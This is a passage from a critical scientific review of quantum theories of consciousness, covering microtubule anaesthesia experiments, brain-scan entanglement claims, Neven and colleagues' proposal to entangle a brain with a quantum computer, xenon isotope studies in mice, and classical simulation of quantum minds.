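Epothilone D and paclitaxel both stabilize microtubules, but they had opposite effects. Epothilone D, which is closely related to the drug Khan and colleagues gave their rats, made the mice *more* sensitive to isoflurane. Neither drug significantly changed how long the mice took to lose the reflex at a fixed concentration, which is closer to what Khan and colleagues measured.

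Ma and Wang describe the mouse study as broadly replicating the rat result, which seems too generous. The mouse study supports the idea that drugs acting on microtubules can change an animal's response to isoflurane, but not the prediction that stabilizing microtubules protects against its effects. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other either, because they used different species, doses and lengths of treatment.

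The evidence from people is also mixed. Khan and colleagues cite a study of breast-cancer patients who had received taxanes, the family of drugs that includes paclitaxel. During surgery, their blood pressure rose more at the incision and they needed more opioid painkillers, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

### How microtubules could matter without quantum effects

Even if better experiments confirm that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, this would not show that consciousness depends on a quantum state inside them. Wiest argues that the rat result supports the quantum model because "we don't know of another (i.e., classical) way" for binding to microtubules to reduce brain activity and cause unconsciousness (Medical Xpress, 2024).

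Microtubules could plausibly affect anaesthesia in classical ways. For example, neurons move mitochondria, which provide their energy, along microtubules. *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity* (Dubey, Datta and colleagues, 2024) reports that zebrafish larvae without one of the motor proteins that pull mitochondria along microtubules were more sensitive to propofol and etomidate, less sensitive to the sedative dexmedetomidine, and normally sensitive to ketamine. Propofol and etomidate also slowed the movement of mitochondria in neurons from normal fish. So a change in transport along microtubules can alter an animal's response to anaesthetics.

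Khan and colleagues objected to the transport explanation because other researchers had traced isoflurane's effect on the connections between neurons to a protein called syntaxin 1A or to mitochondria, not to microtubules. The objection is weak in the case of mitochondria, since neurons need microtubules to deliver them. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026), isoflurane reduces the energy supply at the ends of neurons and disrupts the recycling of the packets that hold signalling chemicals. A drug that changes how many mitochondria reach the ends of neurons could therefore make isoflurane more or less effective.

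Anaesthetics can also affect microtubules chemically. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes experiments in which sevoflurane, urethane and ketamine made microtubules less stable by activating an enzyme that modifies tau, a protein that helps hold microtubules together. A stabilizing drug might simply counteract this loss of stability.

Isoflurane has several well-supported targets besides microtubules. It strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal, and mice with altered GABA receptors are somewhat resistant to it. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) identifies another target, a channel that releases calcium inside cells. Changing a single amino acid stopped the channel from responding to isoflurane, and in blinded tests, mice with an isoflurane-insensitive version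 of the channel were harder to anaesthetize.

This is much stronger evidence than a drug experiment, because the mutation changes one known site. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* similarly proposes replacing particular tryptophans in tubulin to check whether superradiance disappears. Breeding animals with such tubulin would be a natural next step, though the mutation might also damage the microtubules in ways unrelated to superradiance.

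### Signals in neurons and in brain scans

Experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group bear more directly on whether microtubules influence neurons. Khan and colleagues report that the group changed the voltage between two neighbouring cultured neurons by sending in electromagnetic waves at frequencies that make microtubules resonate. Oscillations in the microtubules also matched the neurons' firing better than membrane voltage did. This would be a remarkable result for neuroscience, but resonance alone isn't evidence of a quantum effect. Ma and Wang want independent confirmation that the results are stable and reproducible and meet the quantum conditions of Orch OR.

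In 2022, Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported signs of entanglement in the brains of living people. They borrowed an argument from proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum, which holds that anything able to entangle two quantum systems can't be entirely classical. Their quantum systems were the spins of hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, which MRI scanners detect. They designed a scan that suppresses the ordinary MRI signal and leaves signals from groups of spins. In awake volunteers they found small signals that rose and fell with the heartbeat, and they concluded that some unknown, non-classical brain process was entangling the spins. The signals weakened in sleep, and their quality was correlated with performance on a test of short-term memory.

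If this is right, it would be evidence that large-scale entanglement exists in the brain and is connected with being conscious. But the signal's timing suggests an ordinary explanation. Each heartbeat pushes blood through the brain and makes the tissue pulse, and MRI is very sensitive to movement. According to a published comment, which Ma and Wang summarize, pulsation and blood flow could produce such signals, and small changes to the scan settings can create or remove them. Spins in ordinary liquids also influence one another over long distances through their magnetic fields, which produces similar signals that MRI physicists already understand.

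Kerskens and López Pérez replied that they had controlled for such effects, and called for other centres to repeat the experiment. According to Ma and Wang, nobody had published an independent replication by April 2026. They suggest running the same scan on an inanimate object and on people under deep anaesthesia. The anaesthesia scan wouldn't be decisive, since anaesthetics also change the heartbeat and blood flow. Even if the signal comes from entanglement, the scans don't show that microtubules are its source.

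### Wiest's case for a quantum microtubule theory

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that the evidence above, taken together, supports Orch OR. He notes that anaesthetics are chemically very diverse, but their potency closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, a pattern called the Meyer–Overton correlation. Their doses also add up, so half an effective dose of isoflurane plus half an effective dose of cyclopropane makes one full dose, even though isoflurane acts strongly on GABA receptors and cyclopropane hardly does. Wiest takes this to suggest that all these gases act mainly on one target. A 2008 review found that no ion channel or combination of channels fits the pattern, but it didn't rule out microtubules. In computer models, the potency of several anaesthetics also matches how strongly they bind to tubulin.

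The correlation between an anaesthetic's potency and its solubility in oil is a puzzle for theories based on ion channels, but it doesn't point to tubulin in particular. A gas that dissolves well in oil should bind well to the oily pockets of many proteins, and Dubey and colleagues note that anaesthetics bind to hundreds of them. The evidence that the correlation holds for tubulin comes only from modelling. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute to isoflurane's effect and suggests that such contributions explain the small departures from the correlation.

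He also points out that the same gases stop the movement of single-celled organisms and plants, which have microtubules but no neurons. According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026), Bernard Baars and David Edelman use almost the same fact as an objection, because microtubules occur in all sorts of cells, including those of plants and of brain regions that aren't associated with conscious experience. They think large-scale brain activity distinguishes conscious states. If anaesthetics stop a single cell from moving by acting on its microtubules, that seems more like interference with the cell's machinery than evidence about consciousness.

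Wiest bases the quantum part of the argument on superradiance, Kalra and colleagues' anaesthetic experiment, Bandyopadhyay's resonances and the brain scans. He also cites xenon, whose strength as an anaesthetic seems to depend on its nuclear spin. In *Conscious active inference II*, Wiest and Puniani (2025) call the superradiance result "decisive experimental evidence" and illustrate it with a graph in which the effect grows with the length of a microtubule. But that graph comes from Babcock and colleagues' simulations. Their measurements only compared tubulin with microtubules, and they didn't consider even those measurements conclusive.

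Wiest says the critic offered no classical explanation of the signal in the brain scans, but Ma and Wang's summary of the critic's comment includes at least an outline of one. The lack of a classical explanation wouldn't be strong evidence for entanglement anyway, because nobody has repeated the experiment.

Wiest wants a quantum theory mainly for a philosophical reason. When you see a red apple, different groups of neurons respond to its colour and its shape, but you have a single experience of both. Wiest argues that no classical system can explain this, because everything it does follows from interactions between neighbouring parts. On this view, a tornado is only our name for a pattern in how air molecules move. An entangled state can't be broken down into separate states of its parts, so Wiest thinks only such a state could be a genuine whole with effects of its own.

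Tegmark rejected this problem in the same paper as his decoherence calculation. He compared thoughts to waves on the ocean, which we reasonably treat as objects although the water only bobs up and down. Wiest replies that the waves are objects only for a conscious observer who sees them that way. This reply is fair if an experience must correspond to an indivisible physical thing. But a functionalist would say that an experience is unified if the brain can use its contents together, for instance to reach for the red apple and not the green one, and classical systems can do that.

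Chalmers called a quantum solution of this kind attractive, but worried that the brain doesn't seem to have the stable, large-scale entanglement it would need. Wiest says that the new experiments refute this objection. But none of them has shown entanglement between microtubules in different neurons, so the objection still stands.

Entanglement would also have to end at the boundary of a single mind. Decoherence entangles neurons with the surrounding water and eventually with the world outside the skull, so entanglement alone can't make something one mind. Wiest recognizes this as the "separate subjects problem". Orch OR could set the boundary by counting only matter that collapses together as one experience, but none of the experiments on microtubules has tested whether such collapses occur. Ma and Wang credit Wiest with a specific rule, that the entanglement within a collapsing state corresponds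 to the unity of the experience. They object that the rule depends on substantial metaphysical assumptions and leaves largely open why an experience has its particular quality, such as the redness of the apple.

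## Neven and colleagues' proposal to entangle a brain with a quantum computer

Wiest looks for entanglement within the brain to explain why a person has a unified experience. If entanglement does produce that unity, entangling a brain with more matter might give the person a larger experience. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose trying this with a quantum computer. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum-computing laboratory. His co-authors include the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who earlier challenged Orch OR and, according to the Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness*, is still sceptical that quantum effects matter for the mind.

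### Experience when a superposition forms

Neven and colleagues modify Penrose's rule that a conscious moment occurs when gravity collapses a superposition. They remove gravity because no experiment has yet shown that it causes collapse, and instead adopt Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which collapse is only apparent. They also place the conscious moment at the point where a superposition forms.

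On their view, a system only ever experiences definite states, such as 0 or 1 for a qubit. When a definite state turns into a superposition, the system follows every path at once, and each path has its own sequence of conscious moments. They give examples for three qubits that start as 000:

| Change | Experience |
|---|---|
| 000 stays 000 | None |
| 000 becomes 111 | None |
| 000 becomes a superposition of 100, 010 and 001 | One of the three, with the usual quantum probabilities |
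| The last two qubits become a superposition of 10 and 01 | 10 or 01, for those two qubits only |
| Each qubit separately becomes a superposition of 0 and 1 | Three separate experiences, each of 0 or 1 |

A superposed mind would therefore have several experiences, each with ordinary, definite contents, and none would combine seeing red with seeing green. This was less clear in the preprint of *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), where the system would "choose" one path. The published wording fits many-worlds theory better, since nothing in Everett's equations singles out a path.

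The second row of the table is hard to defend. Quantum computers usually flip a qubit by turning it steadily from |0⟩ to |1⟩, and halfway through, the qubit is in an equal superposition. Whether a flip causes an experience then depends on how finely we divide the time the flip takes.

Interference causes another problem. If the operators apply the Hadamard gate twice to a qubit that starts as 0, the two paths that end in 1 cancel. Neven and colleagues don't discuss whether anyone experiences a path that cancels. If someone does, no measurement could find that person. If nobody does, whether a conscious moment happened after the first gate depends on whether the operators apply the second. That is as odd as the case of the mirrors that might return a quantum computer's escaped photons.

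A program built only from reversible classical gates, such as the controlled-NOT, turns one definite string of bits into another. According to the table, a quantum computer that simulated a whole human mind with such a program would have no experience, while a single qubit that had just gone through a Hadamard gate would have one. Neven and colleagues accept something close to this for ordinary computers, writing that Turing machines "have become intelligent but may never become conscious".

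### The faster-than-light argument

Neven and colleagues say they had to move the conscious moment because Penrose's version would allow signals faster than light. They put three qubits in the state

(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

and suppose that somebody measures the first one. The superposition collapses, so on Penrose's rule there is a conscious moment, but whose? If only the qubit measured first has the experience, relativity causes trouble, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which measurement came first. If all three have it, a person could measure at chosen times and send Morse code to the other two, however far away they are.

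In the journal's published reviews of *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, a referee objects that entanglement can't carry messages, which would leave the argument without a basis. Neven and colleagues reply that they know and teach this, but that Penrose goes beyond textbook theory and so reopens the question.

Their reply doesn't quite rescue the argument. Before anyone measures the first qubit, the second has an even chance of giving 0. Afterwards the state is |000⟩ or |111⟩ with even odds, so the chance is still one half. Suppose the second qubit is part of a person on Mars. If that person's behaviour follows the usual quantum probabilities, they are as likely to press a button whether or not someone on Earth has made the measurement. The measurement might cause them to have a conscious moment, but they couldn't write it down or react to it. Sending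 Morse code this way would require the conscious moment to change how likely the person is to do something.

The signaling objection may still apply to Penrose, because he thinks collapse selects outcomes nonrandomly, and nobody has written down equations that would show whether this allows faster-than-light signals. The problem of which measurement came first is also real, but it arises for any theory in which collapse is an instantaneous physical event, whether or not the theory involves consciousness.

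The new version avoids conscious moments that jump across space, because it places them at the formation of superpositions, which happens through local interactions. But Neven and colleagues bring the problem back when they discuss free choice. They suggest that an organism may have some say in which definite state it experiences next, and that a brain linked to a quantum processor might end up in pleasant states more often than unpleasant ones. Suppose a subject and a distant physicist share the pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and the subject finds 0 pleasant. If the subject can raise the chance of 0 to 60%, the physicist will also get 0 in 60% of measurements, compared with 50% otherwise. A few hundred pairs would be enough to send a "yes" or "no" faster than light.

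They suspect such a power because things that keep us alive tend to feel good. They argue that evolution would not have favoured this link if feelings made no difference to behaviour. This is a fair objection to the view that feelings do nothing, but a functionalist holds that pleasure just is the state that makes an animal seek more of something, which requires no quantum choice.

### The expansion protocol

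Neven and colleagues call their main experiment the expansion protocol. Suppose some part of the brain works as n qubits and the processor has m. The brain's qubits then have N = 2ⁿ definite states and the processor's have M = 2ᵐ. If the two interact without decohering, they can form a superposition of any of the N × M combined states. With three qubits in the brain and two in the processor, describing the two superpositions separately takes 8 + 4 = 12 amplitudes, whereas an entangled state of both can take 8 × 4 = 32. Neven and colleagues conjecture that when a superposition forms in this larger space, the person would have a richer experience, meaning one that takes more bits to describe.

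The multiplication makes the gain sound bigger than it is. By Neven and colleagues' own rule, the person experiences one definite state on each path, and adding m qubits makes that state only m bits longer. A 100-qubit processor would add at most 100 bits to a conscious moment. Simon (2018), in *Can quantum physics help solve the hard problem of consciousness?*, estimates that experience carries at least about 100 bits a second and that visual experience probably carries no more than 100,000. A person might notice the extra bits, but their mind would not grow exponentially.

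Whether the link would expand experience also depends on how it creates entanglement. In the three-qubit example, a Hadamard gate puts one qubit into a superposition, and controlled-NOT gates then copy its value to the others. If the table applies at each step, the Hadamard gate gives the first qubit an experience of 0 or 1. The copying then changes 100 to 111 on one path and leaves 000 unchanged on the other, and neither produces an experience. The three qubits end up entangled without any three-qubit experience, so a link that entangled brain and processor by copying would not expand experience either.

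The operators would ask the subject how they feel, measure the processor's qubits, and check whether the pleasantness of the feelings correlates with the strings of bits. Neven and colleagues hope this would reveal which physical states go with which qualities of experience, and eventually let people "dial in" a chosen one. They say that because the scientist can be the subject, the protocol avoids the usual obstacle to consciousness research, which is that nobody can measure another person's experience.

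A richer report alone wouldn't confirm their conjecture, since a device that fed ordinary signals into the brain could also give someone new sensations. The experiment would need a comparison in which the same link passes on only definite values. Even then, the subject's reports couldn't show whether the brain was still entangled with the processor after the two stopped interacting. Nothing the operators did to the processor at that point, including destroying the entanglement, could change the probabilities of what the subject would say, because otherwise they could use the change to send signals faster than light.

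While the link is active, interference between the brain and the processor could affect what the subject says. That would be a major discovery about how the brain processes information, but the claim that the subject's experience had expanded would still depend on the subject's own report, and people already report expanded consciousness after taking psychedelic drugs. Neven and colleagues offer the "tantalizing conjecture" that such experiences occur when more of the brain's qubits become entangled, but there is no evidence for this.

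Neven and colleagues prefer to settle by experiment which parts of the brain would serve as qubits. They list nuclear spins, as in Fisher's proposal, and two versions of Hameroff's ideas about microtubules and ring-shaped molecules. Today's brain implants can't carry entanglement, but Neven and colleagues suggest that a future link might combine tiny defects in diamond, which sense magnetic fields, with methods for controlling neurons with light. Koch told the Allen Institute that the link is "total science fiction right now" and unlikely in his lifetime.

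The preparatory experiment is much more practical. It uses two well-understood qubits that work at room temperature. Between them is biological material, such as a microtubule, a light-sensitive protein, a nerve cell or a brain organoid (a small ball of neurons grown in a laboratory). Each qubit interacts with the material but not with the other qubit. If the qubits become entangled, the material can't be entirely classical, by the same reasoning that Kerskens and López Pérez applied to their brain scans. Unlike in those scans, the experimenters would control both qubits and could check the entanglement directly.

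A positive result would show that the tissue can carry entanglement, but it would not establish a link to consciousness, because glass fibre can also transmit entangled photons and is not thought to be conscious. A negative result would also be inconclusive, because the qubits might have interacted with the wrong property of the tissue.

### Entanglement and the unity of experience

Neven and colleagues claim that entanglement solves the binding problem, the puzzle of unified experience that motivates Wiest's theory, "without any additional assumptions". Simon argues, much as Wiest does, that an entangled system can be both complex and a genuine whole, while a classical one can't. He proposes that experience corresponds to a large entangled state of spins in the brain, and that photons travelling along axons keep renewing this state. He estimates that the brain emits about a billion photons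 a second, more than enough for the amount of information in experience.

Gambini and Pullin (2024), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem*, use entanglement in a similar way to defend the view that the ingredients of consciousness are present throughout nature. Critics ask how tiny ingredients could combine into one mind. Gambini and Pullin answer that the critics assume that the properties of the parts determine those of the whole, as in classical physics, whereas a quantum system can have exponentially many states that its parts don't determine.

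The match between entanglement and unity is suggestive, but it is only a similarity of structure. Simon himself points out that not every entangled state can be an experience. Take two entangled states of a pair of qubits:

Φ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Ψ = (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2

The state 0.6Φ + 0.8Ψ is also entangled. If every entangled state is an experience, this one is an experience of its own. But if Φ and Ψ are experiences, it is also a superposition of those two, with a 36% chance of the first and a 64% chance of the second. It can't be both, so Simon suggests that only one particular set of entangled states corresponds to definite experiences.

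Simon disagrees with Neven and colleagues on this point. In Simon's version, the state a person experiences is itself entangled, so it has the unity that the argument is meant to explain. In Neven and colleagues' version, the person experiences a definite string such as 100, which is just a list of three separate values, and the entanglement is between that string and alternatives the person doesn't experience. It is hard to see how this would make the experience of 100 any more unified than a row of three ordinary switches.

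Another difficulty for the idea that consciousness depends on spins is that patients stay conscious in an MRI machine, even though its strong magnetic field changes the energies of spins throughout the brain. Simon, following Fisher, answers that the information could be in groups of spins whose magnetism cancels, because an outside field hardly affects such groups.

The expansion protocol makes the problem of the mind's boundary worse. If entangling a brain with 100 qubits enlarges the mind, then decoherence, which entangles the brain with the surrounding air, should enlarge it far more. Neven and colleagues could reply that the air only copies what the brain is already doing, and that copying adds no experience, but then a processor that became entangled with the brain in the same way wouldn't enlarge the mind either.

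### Superposition depends on the basis

The referee who questioned the faster-than-light argument also objected that whether a state counts as a superposition depends on the alternatives one chooses. Write

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

|−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

A Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into |+⟩. In the basis of |0⟩ and |1⟩, this creates a superposition, but in the basis of |+⟩ and |−⟩ it removes one, because |0⟩ equals (|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2. If consciousness arises when a superposition forms, the theory needs a rule for deciding which basis is the right one.

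Neven and colleagues replied that others have solved this problem. Wojciech Zurek argues that the surroundings select the alternatives, because air and light record some properties, such as position, but not others. Deutsch proposed a rule based on how the parts of a system interact. Neven and colleagues also consider choosing whichever alternatives give the system the most integrated information.

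Zurek's answer works well for tables and brains but badly for an isolated quantum processor, whose designers try to stop the surroundings from recording anything. The alternatives in such a processor become fixed only when the operators read out the result, and the operators can choose to apply one more Hadamard gate first. Their choice would then determine what the processor had experienced earlier. Deutsch's rule could apply inside a sealed machine, but it depends on how we divide the machine into parts. Simon raises a related problem. An atomic nucleus can count as one spin or as a collection of protons, neutrons and quarks, and what counts as entangled depends on which description we choose.

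Superpositions are also extremely common. Electrons in rocks and laptops form them constantly, so the rule implies that both have brief moments of experience. Koch accepts that simple forms of consciousness would be much more widespread than people assume, and Neven and colleagues write that a system may contain many minds, most of them very simple. This makes one of their arguments against Penrose look weak. They dismiss the idea that every measured qubit has a conscious moment on the grounds that such moments would then occur "whenever one particle bumps into another". But colliding particles normally end up in an entangled superposition of many directions, so the rule Neven and colleagues propose has much the same consequence.

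### Xenon in eighty mice

The only experimental result behind the programme so far concerns xenon, a chemically inert gas that is also an anaesthetic. Na Li's team in Wuhan compared four of its isotopes in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018). They randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups and found the dose at which half of each group lost the righting reflex. Xenon is too weak to test easily on its own, so every mouse also breathed 0.50% isoflurane. The team then calculated how much xenon the mice would have needed without the isoflurane.

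| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Calculated dose of xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

A higher dose means a weaker anaesthetic, so the isotopes with nuclear spin are about 30% less potent (last column). The isotopes have the same electron shells and almost the same mass, and Li's team calculated that electric fields distort their electron clouds equally. The team suggested that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own effect. Neven and colleagues similarly propose that the spin acts as an extra qubit, which allows larger superpositions and therefore richer experience. If so, xenon-131 should be the weakest anaesthetic, since its spin has four possible states and that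 of xenon-129 has only two. The measured order is the reverse, though the difference is well within the margins of error.

The main result is less secure than it looks in the last column. Converting the measured doses multiplies them by about 4.6 but leaves the margins unchanged. If the margins grew in proportion, 70 ± 4% would become about 70 ± 18%. The gap between the isotopes with and without spin is only about 1.3 standard errors if the original margins are standard errors, but it is much more convincing if they describe how much individual mice varied.

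Mixing the xenon with isoflurane adds another uncertainty. By the team's figures, a 15% dose of xenon-132 is about a fifth of what a mouse would need without isoflurane, so the isoflurane provided nearly four-fifths of the anaesthetic effect. Even if all four isotopes were equally strong, the whole gap could appear if the mice breathing the isotopes with spin received 0.44% isoflurane instead of 0.50%. But the two isotopes with spin gave similar results, as did the two without, so a random dosing error in one group is an unlikely explanation.

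### Chemical explanations and the attempts to repeat the result

Even if the effect is real, it could come from ordinary chemistry that includes a small quantum step. In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2020) propose a mechanism that may also help birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. A chemical reaction leaves two molecules with one unpaired electron each, and the spins of the two electrons start out entangled. Nearby magnetic nuclei change how the spins evolve, which changes what the molecules turn into. Among xenon isotopes, only those with nuclear spin would disturb the electrons in this way.

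Smith and colleagues, including Simon, place the reaction in the NMDA receptor, a protein that passes on excitatory signals between neurons and is thought to be blocked by xenon. Their model gives relative potencies of 0.70 for xenon-129 and 0.71 for xenon-131, compared with 0.67 and 0.71 measured in the mice. This match is weak evidence for the model, because they searched over three adjustable quantities to match two numbers. They also assume that potency is proportional to the share of electron pairs that react in one particular way. One of the proposed molecules, superoxide, would normally lose its spin state in under a billionth of a second, roughly ten times too fast for the model. In *The quantum mind* (Musser, 2024), Peter Hore, who studies the birds' compass, calls the idea "interesting but very speculative".

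Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, object that there is no evidence of such electron pairs where anaesthetics act, and that thermal noise would quickly destroy a large entangled state. The second objection seems misplaced, since the model needs only two electrons to stay entangled for some billionths of a second. They instead rely on chirality, the left- or right-handedness of biological molecules. Chiral molecules let electrons with one spin direction through more easily than electrons with the other, and Wang and Ozturk suggest that this affects how xenon nuclei with spin enter a receptor. They propose a cheap test, which is to dissolve natural xenon, a mixture of isotopes, in fatty membranes and see whether the isotopes with spin dissolve in different proportions.

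Neither explanation requires a superposition that spans many neurons, and neither implies that xenon's spin is part of an experience. A confirmed difference between isotopes would therefore be good evidence that nuclear spin affects anaesthesia, but only very weak evidence for Neven and colleagues' conjecture.

Neven told Musser that the mouse result "may just be wrong". In 2017 he was on a team that gave neurotransmitters a different nuclear spin and found no change in their effect. He and his colleagues planned two replications. Luca Turin's laboratory at the University of Buckingham would measure the pressure at which each isotope immobilizes fruit flies, because xenon doesn't fully anaesthetize flies at normal pressure. Testing many flies would give better statistics than 20 mice per isotope. In California, Kenneth Kosik and Dirk Bouwmeester would record how each isotope affects the electrical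 activity of brain organoids with about 100,000 neurons.

Neither project has yet published a comparison of the isotopes. *Validation of Hyperbaric Pressure System with Xenon Anesthesia for Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) describes a cheap way to anaesthetize fruit flies with xenon at less than four times normal pressure, which would help with such a comparison. In May 2026 Wang and Ozturk still relied only on the 2018 mouse results and wrote that any interpretation "rests critically on the validity and reproducibility of the underlying observation".

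The organoid experiment would test xenon's effect on neurons more directly than its effect on consciousness. Kosik says that an organoid is "not conscious – pretty firmly", although Alysson Muotri, another organoid researcher, is less sure. If Kosik is right and the isotopes still affect organoids differently, the difference doesn't depend on consciousness, and Li's team would lose its reason for thinking that xenon's spin plays a part in experience.

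## What the proposals share, where they differ and what tests could show

Neven and colleagues hope that a person linked to a quantum processor could say whether the link had enriched their experience. Most of the other proposals concern minds that could tell us very little. The table compares the proposals. Wiest's theory shares a row with Penrose and Hameroff's because it builds on theirs.

| Proposal | Is a superposed mind conscious? | Does a reversed mind have experiences? | When does experience occur? | What would count against it? |
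|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch's observer | Yes, as several copies that each see one value | Yes, before the reversal; no position on the reversal itself | While each copy observes | Failed interference tests on a well-isolated observer |
| Albert's bare theory | Yes, but it has no definite belief about which value it saw | No position | No position | The same failed tests |
| Aaronson | No, if its operators could undo the superposition | No | Only in systems that keep making irreversible records | A brain copy that predicts the original person |
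| Chalmers and McQueen | Yes, until the superposition collapses | A collapse would prevent a full reversal | Whenever a system has the right structure | Lasting interference between very different conscious states |
| Wiseman and colleagues' QUALL-E | It has real thoughts if their assumptions hold; they leave feelings open | Its thoughts before the reversal are real on the same terms | While it thinks, before Alice chooses | A violated inequality would refute at least one of the six assumptions |
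| Penrose and Hameroff; Wiest | No | No | When an organized superposition collapses | A heavy superposition that outlasts the predicted lifetime |
| Tegmark | Yes, with one ordinary perception in each branch | No position | During classical brain activity | Superpositions of neurons that last long enough to affect thought |
| Neven and colleagues | Yes, with definite contents on each path | Only if the reversal forms new superpositions | When a superposition forms | Brain tissue that can't carry entanglement |

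Only Chalmers and McQueen allow for a single experience with contradictory contents, and in the version they prefer, any large example would be brief. In the other rows, apart from the bare theory, a superposed mind has either ordinary experiences or none.

The entries about timing are assumptions that nobody has measured. *Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (2023) disputes one of them, arguing that it may not be up to us when and where a quantum AI's thoughts occur. The last column covers only physics and behaviour, not what a superposed mind feels.

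### What a superposed mind could remember

An interference test on a mind has to erase whatever distinguishes its branches, so Deutsch's observer can leave only a note that is the same in both. Steane points out that if someone had an experience that was then completely reversed, it would be debatable whether the person left at the end had ever had it. "Maybe such reversals have happened repeatedly for you and I!" he writes. He stays neutral on whether reversible processes can be conscious, but thinks that trying to erase a conscious being's experience would be deeply problematic.

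The operators can tell the observer about its situation. Steane describes an argument by Ruth Kastner, a philosopher of physics, in which the operators check whether the sealed laboratory is in exactly the superposition they expect. If it is, the check doesn't disturb it, and they can send the result inside. The observer then remembers seeing one value and also has a message confirming that both are present. But the observer learned this from the operators, not by introspection, and the message is identical in both branches.

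Heaney (2026), in *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer*, suggests what a sealed quantum mind might have in place of ordinary memories. She starts from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems. Broadcasting involves copying, and no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, so she replaces the copies with entanglement. Consider two states of three qubits:

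(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

(|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√2

Any one or two of the qubits behave identically in both states. But if the operators apply a Hadamard gate to each of the three and then measure them, the state with the plus sign always gives an even number of 1s, and the state with the minus sign always gives an odd number. Only the machine as a whole holds information about the sign. In Heaney's model, memory is a lasting pattern of such correlations, which the machine could not turn into a narrative.

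Heaney doesn't claim that quantum computers are conscious, but her suggestion is unusually specific about what a new kind of experience might contain. The machine could also report on that content. A fourth qubit could record whether the number of 1s would be even, without disturbing the other three. The machine could then report the sign correctly, but so could a measuring device that felt nothing.

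### Imitating a quantum mind on an ordinary computer

An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of everything a quantum computer might output, then choose an output at random with those probabilities. The usual method stores one complex number for every possible string of bits. At 16 bytes each, N qubits need 16 × 2ᴺ bytes:

| Qubits | Memory |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64 GiB |
| 40 | 16 TiB |
| 50 | 16,384 TiB |

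Storing the full state of 50 qubits at 16 bytes per number takes 2⁵⁴ bytes, or about 18 million gigabytes. In *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) stored each number in 2 bytes, usually with some loss of precision, which cut the total to 2,048 TiB, spread over 16,384 processors. Each extra qubit doubles the memory, and 300 qubits would require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

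An ordinary computer can imitate some quantum computations with much less work, including Deutsch's experiment. His observer looks at one qubit, and if the rest of its program uses only reversible classical gates, the superposition never has more than two parts until the final test. An ordinary computer can run the observer twice, showing it 0 the first time and 1 the second, and compare the notes. It prints "pass" if they match and tosses a coin if they differ. The results have exactly the probabilities that quantum theory predicts. Jones and Müller estimate that error-corrected quantum gates are at least ten million times slower than ordinary ones, so the imitation would also finish far sooner. The work grows exponentially again if the thinking itself creates many superpositions, as in Preskill's story of the machine that factors a huge number.

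An outside observer could detect a computationally demanding imitation of a mind by how slowly it runs, but the imitated mind could not. According to *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022), a simulated machine can have the full quantum speed-up by its own clock and cannot compute how much time the computer running it takes.

Two ordinary computers too far apart to signal to each other could not violate the inequality in the QUALL-E experiment, so a violation at that distance would also rule out an imitation. It would show that QUALL-E's hardware is quantum, but not what QUALL-E experiences.

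A computational functionalist should conclude that an ordinary computer imitating a quantum computer has whatever experience the quantum computer has. Superposed hardware would then give a mind nothing that a slower ordinary machine couldn't. In the imitation of Deutsch's experiment, the obvious candidates for conscious subjects are two ordinary minds, each of which saw one value. A functionalist could deny that the imitation shares the quantum computer's experience by requiring the same internal organization as well as the same outputs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds it unclear whether quantum computation counts as digital, which affects how far a quantum theory of mind conflicts with the view that digital computation is enough for consciousness.

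Opponents of functionalism conclude that an imitation of a conscious system may feel nothing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a 2024 argument that, according to integrated information theory (IIT), an ordinary computer can simulate another system perfectly without sharing its experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes more generally that typical computers aren't suited to consciousness, however much they behave like us. If so, a machine with no experience could describe a superposed experience as convincingly as a machine that had one.

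Penrose would deny that a computer could successfully imitate a human being, since he thinks human understanding isn't computable. But even proof that humans can do something no computer can wouldn't point to quantum effects. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites Hava Siegelmann's argument that analog neural networks could compute things no digital computer can, if their connection strengths could be any real number.

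### Machines that say what their makers built them to say

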